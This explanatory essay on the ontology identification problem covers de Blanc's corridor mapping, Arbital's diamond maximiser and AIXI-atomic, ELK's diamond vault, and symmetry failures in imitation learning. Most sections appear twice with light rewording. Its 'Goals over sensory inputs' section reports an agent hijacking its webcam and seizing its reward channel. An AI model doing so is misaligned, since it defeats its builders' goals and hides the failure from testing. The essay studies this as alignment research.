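# When a mapping between two models of the same world preserves an agent's predictions and goals

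## Why does a change of model put an agent's goal at risk?

An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose between actions, it needs a *model* of its surroundings, which researchers in this field also call an *ontology*. A model consists of states, objects and variables, with rules for how they change and what they make the agent observe. The goal usually refers to items in the agent's model. But agents learn, and a better model may not contain those items. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. The goal may not be well defined in the new model, and the agent cannot plan towards it until something settles what it now means. The *ontology identification problem* is the task of finding the things an agent's goal is about in whatever model the agent uses.

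### A corridor that turns out longer than expected

A small example from de Blanc introduces most of the vocabulary. An agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A *state* of this model is one way the world could be, here the square the agent occupies. What the agent sees is an *observable*, a quantity it can check directly. Its exact position is a *latent variable*, which the agent does not observe but uses to explain what it sees. The two middle squares look the same, but a step right reaches the end of the corridor from only one of them. A *utility function* gives each state a number for how much the agent wants it. This agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so the right-hand square gets 1 and the others get 0.

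Now the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function is defined on the four states of its old model. To apply it to the new model, the agent needs a *mapping*, a function (possibly probabilistic) from the states or variables of one model to those of the other.

De Blanc maps states of the new model to states of the old one, even though the goal has to be carried from old to new. The agent's utility function *U* assigns numbers only to states of the old model, so it can't be applied directly to a new state *s*. If the mapping φ turns each new state into an old one, *U*(φ(*s*)) gives the agent the missing utility for *s*. If φ returns probabilities over old states instead of a single state, the agent takes the average utility, weighted by those probabilities.

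Suppose φ sends the two ends to the two ends, the second and fourth squares to the old middle squares, and the new central square to either old middle square with probability ½. The goal of standing at the right end survives intact: 1 for the last square, 0 for the rest. Had the agent wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new central square would have received a utility of 0.5, a number that nobody chose. So a mapping can serve one goal perfectly and another badly. A mapping becomes a *translation* when somebody claims that it preserves what the terms mean, for prediction or for goals, and the claim needs an argument. (De Blanc also wrote an algorithm that searches for φ by comparing the structure of the two models.)

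Two quantities from information theory help measure how far apart two models are. *Entropy*, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures in bits how uncertain a probability distribution leaves the agent. *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), measures how poorly a distribution *Q* approximates a distribution *P*. It is zero when the two are the same and generally changes if they are swapped.

Suppose the agent knows only that it is at neither end, thinks each middle square equally likely, and steps right. On the old four-square model, it will see the right end with probability ½, an entropy of 1 bit. On the five-square model, the probability is ⅓ and the entropy is about 0.92 bits. If the five-square model is correct, the divergence of the old prediction from the true one is only about 0.08 bits. But if the agent steps right twice, it is certain to see the right end on the old model, while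 on the five-square model there is a ⅓ probability that it will not. The divergence is then infinite, because the old model gives probability zero to something that can happen. If the agent did not see the right end after two steps, it would have to give up the old model.

### Two situations with the same gap

De Blanc's other example is harder than the corridor, where both models contain squares. An agent that uses classical physics has the goal of maintaining a particular temperature in some region of space. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the utility function does too. Then the agent gets a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Physicists kept measuring temperature after the same change, so there is presumably a way to translate the goal, but the agent has no rule for finding it.

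A change in a person's beliefs can put her goals at risk too. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), which credits de Blanc with first defining the problem, describes a devout Christian who helps the poor to follow the Bible's teaching and then loses her faith. She may go on helping the poor, but she has to ground the goal in something else, such as the common good. One important difference is that she decides for herself which of her old goals still deserve her effort, whereas the designer of an artificial agent typically wants the goal kept whatever the agent learns.

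In the other situation, the agent stays the same, but a person wants to know what its model implies about things the person cares about, and the model is not in human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictive part might have one variable for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value represents what is there. The owner thinks with a single variable, the diamond's location, which can be "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The mapping is easy to describe in this case. It searches the positions for the diamond and checks which of the owner's options that position falls under. The AI's model is the *fine* one because it distinguishes positions that the owner's *coarse* model merges. A *reporter* is a learned mapping of this sort, from an AI system's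 internal state to answers in human terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes learning how to map between an AI's model and a human's as its core difficulty.

In both situations, the mapping runs from the model used for prediction to the model in which somebody stated the goal. Christiano and colleagues consider the difference from ontological crises mostly a matter of framing. That seems right for the mathematics, but De Blanc's agent starts with both models, while someone who examines a trained neural network first has to work out what its model is.

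### The diamond maximiser

The best-known version of the problem comes from Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up for discussing AI safety. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks for a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The program may use unlimited computing power. Diamond is a convenient target because it has a crisp definition, carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to convey anything as complicated as human values. Two unknowns remain even so:

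- **Unknown substrate.** What is a carbon atom? A nucleus with six protons, perhaps, but then what is a proton? If the answer is quarks, there may be something beneath quarks that no physicist has found.
- **Unknown representation.** The programmers might know exactly what diamond is and still have no idea where to find it in the agent's model.

Arbital's technical tutorial, *ontology identification*, distinguishes the problem of binding a goal to an unknown territory (the world) from that of binding it to an unknown map (the agent's model of the world). The map is likely to cause trouble first. Suppose the programmers show the agent some graphite and a diamond through its webcam, and note which parts of its model become active. If the agent then finds a more efficient way to encode the same world, their notes no longer identify diamond in its model, even though the agent has learned no new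 physics.

Looking inside an agent's hypotheses may not reveal how many diamonds there are. AIXI, for example, is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its future sensory inputs and rewards. It gives simpler programs more weight, drops those that predict wrongly, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Only the inputs and outputs of these programs have a fixed meaning, so nothing inside them has to be recognisable as a diamond. In an extreme example from Arbital, a program predicts AIXI's inputs well by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To find "the amount of diamond" there, a utility function would have to locate the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would fail if the civilisation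 had not kept count.

So Arbital restricts the hypotheses to ones that a programmer can read. In this variant, AIXI-atomic, each hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, in a common format. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, each with a list of the atoms bonded to it, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The thought experiment assumes that the programmers' classical rules reproduce every phenomenon they have observed so far, and that the agent knows how simulated light striking its webcam becomes sensory data. The agent then runs in the real universe, which is not classical, and sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments that its programmers had never heard of.

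A human chemist would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because none of its hypotheses describes a universe of nuclei. It has to explain the experiments with classical atoms, and the simplest explanation is probably an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The type-6 atoms in this hypothesis are all in the outer universe that contains the computer, so the agent acts to increase the expected amount of diamond there. It is unclear what the agent would actually do, and Arbital does not offer a prediction.

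Widening the agent's set of hypotheses to include quantum universes does not help. The agent ranks an action *a* by its expected utility, the sum over hypotheses *h* of *P*(*h*) × E[*U* | *h*, *a*]. If the utility function returns 0 for all quantum universes because they contain no type-6 objects, those terms are the same for every action and cannot affect the ranking. Even if the agent puts 999,999 parts in a million of its probability on quantum physics, the remaining one part determines the ranking. An action that fills the solar system with real diamond gains no expected utility from doing so, and ranks below any action with the slightest expected benefit in the imagined outer universe. *Ontology identification* notes that, in general, an agent behaves identically whether it gives quark universes zero probability or constant utility.

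The example shows that accurate prediction is no evidence that a goal has kept its meaning. AIXI-atomic forecasts its webcam's output about as well as a quantum physicist could. Its utility function also stays defined, unlike that of de Blanc's temperature-keeper, but the numbers it returns measure the wrong thing.

Arbital calls the missing step *utility rebinding* and states that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That is a little too strong, because de Blanc had already published one for small models, though it would not translate a goal about atoms into one about quantum fields. Even a good formula would leave borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

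### Goals over sensory inputs

If an agent's utility function refers only to its sensor inputs, no change of model can disturb it, because the set of inputs the sensors can deliver stays the same even when the agent's physical theories change. AIXI works like this, since it maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. Arbital makes the same complaint, using the example of an agent whose goal is to get pictures of diamonds from a webcam. The agent can build a device that takes over the camera and shows the agent pictures of diamonds, which is far easier than making diamonds. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds that a sufficiently intelligent system behaves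 as intended only until it gains decisive control over its reward channel, so a test before then would not reveal the problem.

The escape works by giving up the goal that was worth preserving. The vault's owner wants the diamond to be in the vault, and footage of it on a pedestal doesn't meet that goal.

### Christiano's objection

Everything so far assumes that somebody writes the goal by hand in the terms of a particular model. Paul Christiano, in comments on Arbital's page, doubts that anybody would. The serious proposals specify goals indirectly, so that the agent learns what a word refers to from its perceptions. The process that first taught the agent what a "programmer" is can teach it again under a new physical theory. More likely, the agent's beliefs about programmers would adjust by themselves as its physics changed, and would help it choose between theories.

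One worry raised on Arbital is that an agent unsure how to reinterpret its goal might not be able to ask its programmers, because it might no longer know where to find them after learning that programmers consist of carbon atoms and then finding only quantum fields. On Christiano's view, this can happen only if someone defined "programmer" in terms of atoms. He suspects that the whole problem arises only because of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point at the diamond in it. Six months later he still thought the concern was serious, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had arrived at it independently. When he pressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, they fell back on a subtler justification that he could not find in any public writing.

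An agent that learns its goal may still lose it when its model changes. Soares, who worked at MIRI, describes a system that learns to value diamond from labelled examples, then loses that goal when it adopts a model that includes nuclear physics. But the failure comes from a tool that the programmers hard-coded to find atoms in the first model, so Christiano could fairly reply that this is the same problem as with a hand-written goal. Soares suggests letting the methods that infer a better model also reinterpret the training data and reattach the labels, which is close to Christiano's own idea. Soares calls this promising but thinks it needs new ideas before anyone could formalise it. Christiano expects much of it to come with ordinary learning, and neither offers a demonstration.

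I find it hard to see how learning could settle the matter alone, because labels are compatible with more than one referent.

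## Why does a change of model put an agent's goal at risk?

An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose between actions, it needs a *model* of its surroundings, also called an *ontology*. A model is a set of states, objects and variables, with rules for how they change and what they make the agent observe. The goal usually refers to items in that model. But agents learn, and a better model may not contain those items. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The original goal may not be well defined in the new model, and the agent cannot plan towards it until its new meaning is settled. The *ontology identification problem* is the task of finding the things that the goal is about inside whatever model the agent uses.

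### A corridor longer than the agent thought

A small example from de Blanc introduces most of the vocabulary. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A *state* of this model is one way the world could be, here the square the agent occupies. What the agent sees is an *observable*, a quantity it can check directly. Its exact position is a *latent variable*, which the agent does not observe but uses to explain what it sees. The two middle squares look the same, but a step right reaches the end of the corridor from only one of them. A *utility function* gives each state a number for how much the agent wants it. This agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so the right-hand square gets 1 and the others get 0.

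Now the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function is defined on the four states of its old model. To keep using that function, the agent needs a *mapping*, a function (possibly probabilistic) from the states or variables of one model to those of the other.

De Blanc maps states of the new model to states of the old one, although the goal has to be carried from the old model to the new. A utility function takes a state and returns a number, but the agent's function *U* accepts only old states. If the mapping φ turns each new state *s* into an old one, the agent can use *U*(φ(*s*)) as the utility of *s*. Where φ returns probabilities over old states instead of a single state, the agent averages the utilities of those states, weighted by their probabilities.

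Suppose φ sends the two ends to the two ends, the second and fourth squares to the old middle squares, and the new central square to either old middle square with probability ½. The goal of standing at the right end survives intact: 1 for the last square, 0 for the rest. Had the agent wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the new central square would have received a utility of 0.5, a number that nobody chose. So a mapping can serve one goal perfectly and another badly. A mapping becomes a *translation* when somebody claims that it preserves what the terms mean, for prediction or for goals, and the claim needs an argument. (De Blanc also wrote an algorithm that searches for φ by comparing the structure of the two models.)

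Two quantities from information theory help measure how far apart two models are. *Entropy* measures the agent's uncertainty under a probability distribution and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how poorly a distribution *Q* approximates a distribution *P* and equals Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes its value.

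Suppose the agent knows only that it is at neither end, thinks each middle square equally likely, and steps right. On the four-square model, it will see the right end with probability ½, an entropy of 1 bit. On the five-square model, the probability is ⅓ and the entropy is about 0.92 bits. If the five-square model is correct, the divergence of the old prediction from the true one is only about 0.08 bits. If the agent instead steps right twice, it is certain to see the right end on the four-square model, but has a one in three chance of not seeing it on the five-square model. The divergence is then infinite, because the old model gives probability zero to something that can happen. Not seeing the right end after two steps would force the agent to give up the old model.

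### Two situations with the same gap

The corridor is an easier case than de Blanc's other example, because both corridor models contain squares. In the other example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility function does too. Then the agent gets a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Physicists kept using thermometers after the same change, so there is presumably a way to carry the goal over to the new model, but the agent has no rule for finding it.

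People face a similar problem. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) is a philosophy thesis that credits de Blanc with first defining the problem. It describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because she considers it a biblical duty, and then loses her faith. She may keep helping the poor, but she needs another basis for that goal, such as the common good. The analogy is loose because the former believer decides for herself which of her old goals still deserve her effort, whereas the designer of an artificial agent typically wants it to keep its goal whatever it learns.

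In the other situation, the agent doesn't change. A person wants to know what an agent's model implies about things the person cares about, but the model is not in human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The part of the system that makes predictions might have one variable for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value represents what is at that point. The owner thinks with a single variable, the diamond's whereabouts, which can be "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The mapping is easy to describe in this case. It finds the diamond's position in the AI's model and gives the owner's option that includes that position. The AI's model is the *fine* one because it distinguishes positions that the owner's *coarse* model merges. A *reporter* is a learned mapping of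 this sort, from an AI system's internal state to answers in human terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes learning to map between an AI's model and a human's as its core difficulty.

In both situations the mapping runs from the model that makes the predictions to the model in which somebody stated the goal. Christiano and colleagues consider the contrast with ontological crises mostly a matter of framing. That seems right for the mathematics, but de Blanc's agent starts with both models, while someone examining a trained neural network first has to work out what its model is.

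### The diamond maximiser

The best-known version of the problem comes from Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up for discussing AI safety. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the task of writing a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The program may use unlimited computing power. Diamond is a convenient target because it can be defined precisely as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four others, so the programmer doesn't have to specify anything as complicated as human values.

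Two things are still unknown. The first is the *substrate*, or what the world is ultimately made of. We might define a carbon atom as one with six protons in its nucleus, but protons may be made of quarks, and quarks may be made of something physicists haven't found. The second is the *representation*, or how the agent's model describes the world. The programmers might know exactly what diamond is and still not know where to find it in that model. Arbital's technical tutorial, *ontology identification*, describes these two problems as binding a goal to an unknown territory and to an unknown map.

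A change in how the agent represents the world is likely to cause trouble before any discovery of new physics does. Suppose the programmers show the agent some graphite and a diamond through its webcam, and note which parts of its model become active. If the agent then finds a more efficient way to encode the same world, the programmers can no longer use their notes to find diamond in the model.

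An agent's hypotheses may predict well without representing diamonds in a form that a utility function can count. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, has this problem. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its future sensory inputs and rewards. It gives simpler programs more weight, drops those that predict wrongly, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Only the inputs and outputs of these programs have a fixed meaning. Arbital gives an extreme example in which a program might predict AIXI's inputs well by simulating a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To find "the amount of diamond" there, a utility function would have to locate the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if the civilisation had kept count.

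So Arbital restricts the hypotheses to ones that a programmer can read. In this variant, AIXI-atomic, every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, in a common format. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, each with a list of the atoms it bonds to, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. The thought experiment assumes that the programmers' classical rules reproduce every phenomenon they have observed, and that the agent knows how simulated light striking its webcam becomes sensory data. Then the agent runs in the real universe, which is not classical, and sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments that its programmers had never heard of.

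A human chemist would conclude that carbon atoms are really nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because its hypotheses include only universes of classical atoms. Its simplest explanation of the experiments is probably that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. In this hypothesis, all the type-6 atoms are in the outer universe that contains the computer, so the agent acts to increase the expected amount of diamond there. It is unclear what the agent would actually do, and Arbital does not make a prediction.

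Widening the agent's narrow set of hypotheses does not solve the problem. The agent ranks an action *a* by its expected utility, the sum over hypotheses *h* of *P*(*h*) × E[*U* | *h*, *a*]. Suppose the set includes quantum universes, and the utility function returns 0 for all of them because it finds no type-6 objects there. Those terms are the same for every action, so they cannot affect the ranking. Even if the agent gives quantum physics a probability of 999,999 in a million, the hypotheses that share the remaining one in a million determine the ranking. An action that fills the solar system with real diamond gains no expected utility from doing so, and ranks below any action with the slightest expected benefit in the imagined outer universe. *Ontology identification* makes the general point that an agent behaves identically whether it gives quark universes zero probability or constant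 utility.

The example shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a goal has kept its meaning. AIXI-atomic predicts its webcam's output about as well as a quantum physicist could. Its utility function also stays defined, unlike that of de Blanc's temperature-keeper, but the numbers it returns measure the wrong thing.

Arbital calls the missing step *utility rebinding*. De Blanc had already published a candidate formula for small models, so Arbital's statement that nobody has one is a little too strong, but his formula would not translate a goal from a model of atoms to a model of quantum fields. Even a good formula would leave borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

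### Goals over sensory inputs

A change of model cannot disturb a utility function that refers only to the agent's sensor inputs, because the set of inputs that the sensors can deliver stays the same even if the agent's physical theories change. AIXI, for example, maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Arbital's webcam example illustrates the same problem. An agent that wants pictures of diamonds can build a device that takes over the camera and shows it those pictures, without making any diamonds. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, adds that a sufficiently intelligent system behaves as its builders intended only until it gains decisive control over its reward channel, so testing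 it before then might not expose the problem.

This workaround gives up the goal that was worth preserving. The vault's owner wants the diamond to be in the vault, not just footage of it on a pedestal.

### Christiano's objection

Everything so far assumes that somebody writes the goal by hand in the terms of a particular model. Paul Christiano, in comments on Arbital's page, doubts that anybody would, because the serious proposals specify goals indirectly, so that the agent learns what a word refers to from its perceptions. If the agent adopts a new physical theory, it can relearn what a "programmer" is in the same way it first learned it. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust automatically as its physics changed, and would even help it revise that physics.

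An agent that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers. A worry raised on Arbital is that the agent might no longer know where to find them, having learned that programmers consist of carbon atoms and then found only quantum fields. Christiano thinks this would happen only if someone had defined "programmer" in terms of atoms. He suspects that the whole problem arises only because of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point at the diamond in it. Six months later he still thought the concern was serious, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have arrived at it independently. When he pressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they fell back on a subtler justification that he could not find in any public writing.

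Having an agent learn its goal may not solve the problem. Soares, who worked at MIRI, describes a system that learns to value diamond from labelled examples but loses that goal when its model changes to include nuclear physics. But the programmers in his example hard-coded a tool for finding atoms in the first model, and that tool fails, so Christiano could fairly reply that the failure again comes from a hand-written goal. Soares suggests a repair close to Christiano's own idea, in which the methods that infer a better model also reinterpret the training data and reattach the labels. Soares calls this promising but thinks it needs new ideas before anyone could come close to formalising it. Christiano expects much of it to come with ordinary learning, but neither offers a demonstration.

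If Christiano is right, the classical-atom agent is a warning against a design that nobody should use anyway. But an agent that learns its concepts still raises the question of what a learned word refers to. Suppose "diamond" means whatever causes the pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. *Ontology identification* points out that the cause could be the light that reflects off the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressure that produced it, or the laws of physics. More varied pictures might narrow this down. But an agent that maximises something searches for extreme cases, so the concept also has to exclude every other white sparkly thing, including those that nobody thought to photograph. A later post, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes a scenario in which relatively simple training techniques produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. For this to succeed,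 training has to produce an AI that pursues diamonds and not some odd proxy for them, so the question of reference becomes a question about training.

Christiano returned to the problem in the vault report. People can label only situations they understand, and the AI's best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" as people use those words. It is then unclear how people could label anything beyond the camera footage. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal terms are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. They do not expect the mismatch to look like a revolution in physics. Their example is large language models, in which researchers recognise some of the structure but fail to recognise much else. They could not say whether ontology identification accounts for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty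 of eliciting an AI's knowledge.

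## Can a mapping be found by comparing the structure of the two models?

De Blanc's algorithm for finding φ uses only what the two models predict about the effects of actions and about the agent's sensors, without labelled examples or hints about which new state corresponds to which old one. If these predictions were enough, an agent could carry its goal into a new model without help. A programmer could also state the utility function once, in a model she understands, and have the algorithm translate it into a family of other models before she switches the agent on.

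### The method

The algorithm works on *finite state models*. At each time step, the agent acts, the model enters a hidden state that depends (perhaps randomly) on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Each action *x* has a transition matrix *T*ˣ, in which each column lists the probabilities of the next states given the current state. Each column of an output matrix *A* lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in one state. The four-square corridor has two actions and three possible readings, so its model consists of two 4 × 4 transition matrices and one 3 × 4 output matrix.

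The map φ is also a matrix. Each column corresponds to a new state and gives a probability distribution over the old states. If *U* is a row of utilities for the four old states, the translated utility is *U*φ, a row of utilities for the five new states.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions:

1. It depends only on the structure of the models, so the names of the states make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic (identical apart from the names of their states), φ is an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves every prediction.
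3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly an isomorphism.

Only the near-isomorphism condition has much practical use, since an agent whose new model was identical to its old one would have no crisis. In support of this condition, De Blanc argues that because both models describe the same reality, they should resemble it and therefore each other. This argument seems weak for the cases that motivated the problem. A classical and a quantum model of a heated room may predict the same reading on every thermometer without having states that match one to one.

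To measure how close φ is to an isomorphism, de Blanc borrows the idea of *bisimulation* from computer science, where each of two systems can simulate the other. This takes a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. To predict the result of an action in the new model using only the old transition matrix, the agent can translate its current state with φ, apply the old matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ will be close to *T*₁ˣ. This condition is a version of *commuting*, the property that translating and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then translating, with an added translation back. The new model should simulate the old one equally well, and their sensor readings should match. The algorithm scores each mismatch by KL divergence, column by column, with a model's own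 matrix as the true distribution and the translated one as the approximation.

The printed formula for the total score contains a slip. It compares *A*₁ with φ⁻¹*A*₀φ, a product that does not exist, because *A*₀ returns sensor readings and φ⁻¹ accepts only states. In the corridor it would mean multiplying a 5 × 4 matrix by a 3 × 4 one. The text of the paper has the right version, in which *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁ and *A*₁φ⁻¹ close to *A*₀. So the quantity to minimise is

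Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹),

where *D* is the summed KL divergence of the columns. A perfect match scores zero.

In a forum thread about Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader complained that nothing explains the choice of KL divergence, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry does little harm here, because the sum covers both directions and stays the same if we swap the two models. KL divergence does, however, force the algorithm to spread probability over several squares, which is how utilities like 0.5 can arise. If φ⁻¹ sent each old square to a single new one, it would cover at most four of the five new squares. The agent can step onto all five, so the approximation would give zero probability to a possible outcome and the score would be infinite.

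### The corridor in numbers

De Blanc minimised the score by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The program found several local optima. The best φ from ten runs was:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

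This is the φ described earlier, except that the entries in the central column differ slightly from ½. φ⁻¹ sends the ends to the ends. It sends old square 2 to new square 2 with probability 0.715 and to the new central square with probability 0.270. It sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715 and to the new central square with probability 0.283.

De Blanc remarks that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so mapping to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. The printed φφ⁻¹ gives old square 3 a probability of 0.137 of coming back as old square 1, which makes that column add up to 1.136 instead of 1. This is a misprint, because multiplying the published matrices gives 0.001, and correcting it brings φφ⁻¹ closer to the identity. However, old squares 2 and 3 return to themselves with a probability of only about 0.85.

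The trip that starts in the new model is less reliable. The two end squares always return to themselves, and squares 2 and 4 do so with probability 0.715, but the central square does so with probability only 0.276. It is more likely to come back as square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355). The result is therefore "close to the identity" only at the ends of the corridor. Any algorithm would produce some loss. Each of the four old squares distributes a total probability of 1 among the new squares, so the five return probabilities cannot add up to more than 4. In the published solution, they add up to about 3.7.

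A step right from the central square always leads to square 4, but because of this loss, an agent predicting through the old model would give square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. With the corrected formula, the published maps score about 9.9 bits in total, of which about 7.6 come from using the four-square model to predict movement in the five-square one.

The original goal of standing at the right end is still preserved, as (0, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer. He allows a much less plausible one, that the agent might stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. That square is as far from the left end as the old goal was, but the algorithm gives it a utility of 0.

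The goal "stand in the third cell" translates differently. The row (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so the agent now prefers the fourth cell and values the third about half as much. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, the third cell is two steps from the left end and the fourth is one step from the right end. The algorithm gives the fourth cell the higher value because a step right from there reaches the end, as it did from the third cell in the old corridor. This may not be what the programmer meant. If she chose the third cell because there was a charging point two steps from the left end, the agent will walk past it.

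### States that behave alike and differ in value

The two ends of the corridor are easy to match because each produces its own sensor reading. A vault might instead contain either a diamond or a glass copy, which look identical on camera. The agent's old model has two states, *D* (diamond) with utility 1 and *G* (glass) with utility 0. The agent can leave the stone alone, which keeps the state the same, or swap it for the other one, which switches the state. The agent then acquires a new model, whose states *P* and *Q* behave exactly as the old ones do.

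| Mapping | Score | Utility of *P* | Utility of *Q* | Best action in *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* to *D*, *Q* to *G* | 0 | 1 | 0 | Leave |
| *P* to *G*, *Q* to *D* | 0 | 0 | 1 | Swap |
| Each to *D* or *G* with probability ½ | 8 bits | ½ | ½ | Either |

Two mappings have a perfect score, but they lead to opposite actions in each state. The random starting values determine which one hill-climbing finds. More computing power would not help, since no mapping can score higher.

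The same thing happens whenever the old model has a symmetry, meaning a way of exchanging its states that leaves every matrix unchanged. Applying the exchange after φ gives another mapping with the same score. The two mappings give the same translated goal only if *U* assigns equal values to the exchanged states. Comparing structure can therefore determine what a goal means only up to the old model's symmetries, and people often care about differences that a model's dynamics do not reflect.

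Symmetry also brings two of de Blanc's conditions into conflict. The first is that the mapping φ depends only on the models' structure. Such a mapping could not favour *D* over *G* as the match for *P*, so it would have to split *P* evenly between them. The second is that φ is an isomorphism when the two models are isomorphic, as they are here, but an even split is not an isomorphism.

Extra information could break the tie. If the agent could weigh the stone, and diamond and glass gave different readings, only one mapping would score zero. Knowing that the vault contained the diamond at some moment that the new model describes as *P* would also help. But the algorithm cannot use this knowledge, because de Blanc's finite state models do not specify which state the world is in at any particular time.

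In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers usually define bisimulation more strictly. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the standard version, in which two states are bisimilar only if they have the same expected reward and equivalent futures. By this definition, *D* and *G* are different. De Blanc's score has no term for reward, and it probably could not have one, because the algorithm is supposed to find the utilities of the new states.

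De Blanc also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and the corridor result depends on this assumption. If the algorithm could rename actions and sensor readings as well as states, it could match the corridor with its own mirror image without worsening the score. The agent would then go and stand at the left end.

A similar mirror-image error occurred in experiments with simulated robots. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for training one robot to imitate another with a different body, without specifying which states or actions correspond. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points using only the distances within each set. Computing it involves finding the matching between the sets that best preserves these distances. The method transferred a swing-up movement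 from a pendulum, which has three state dimensions, to a pole on a cart, which has five. But a reflection leaves all distances unchanged, so the method can't distinguish a correct matching from its mirror image. A walking robot given a single demonstration by a running "cheetah" learned to move forwards or backwards depending on the random seed.

This did not surprise Fickinger and colleagues. Their theorem assumes that the two robots' worlds have the same structure, and it guarantees optimal behaviour only up to transformations that preserve distances. The method succeeded in a maze they had reflected because every such transformation of a good route was also a good route. They note that running the method with several seeds can find the right behaviour. That is a sensible remedy for a walking robot, because an observer can tell which way it should go. The vault's owner could not choose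 between the two mappings this way, because the picture looks the same under both.

Near-symmetry causes a milder version of the problem. Zweig and Bruna (2020), in *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation*, study two models that are identical except for the names of their states, with no rewards in either. Fixing how an expert chooses actions turns each model into a Markov chain, a random walk over states with fixed probabilities. They prove that if the chain is asymmetric enough, an algorithm that knows both chains exactly can recover the correct matching in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. The algorithm rescales each chain's transition matrix and computes the matrix's singular vectors, which give every state a numerical fingerprint. It then pairs the states whose fingerprints agree, and the asymmetry guarantees that only one pairing fits.

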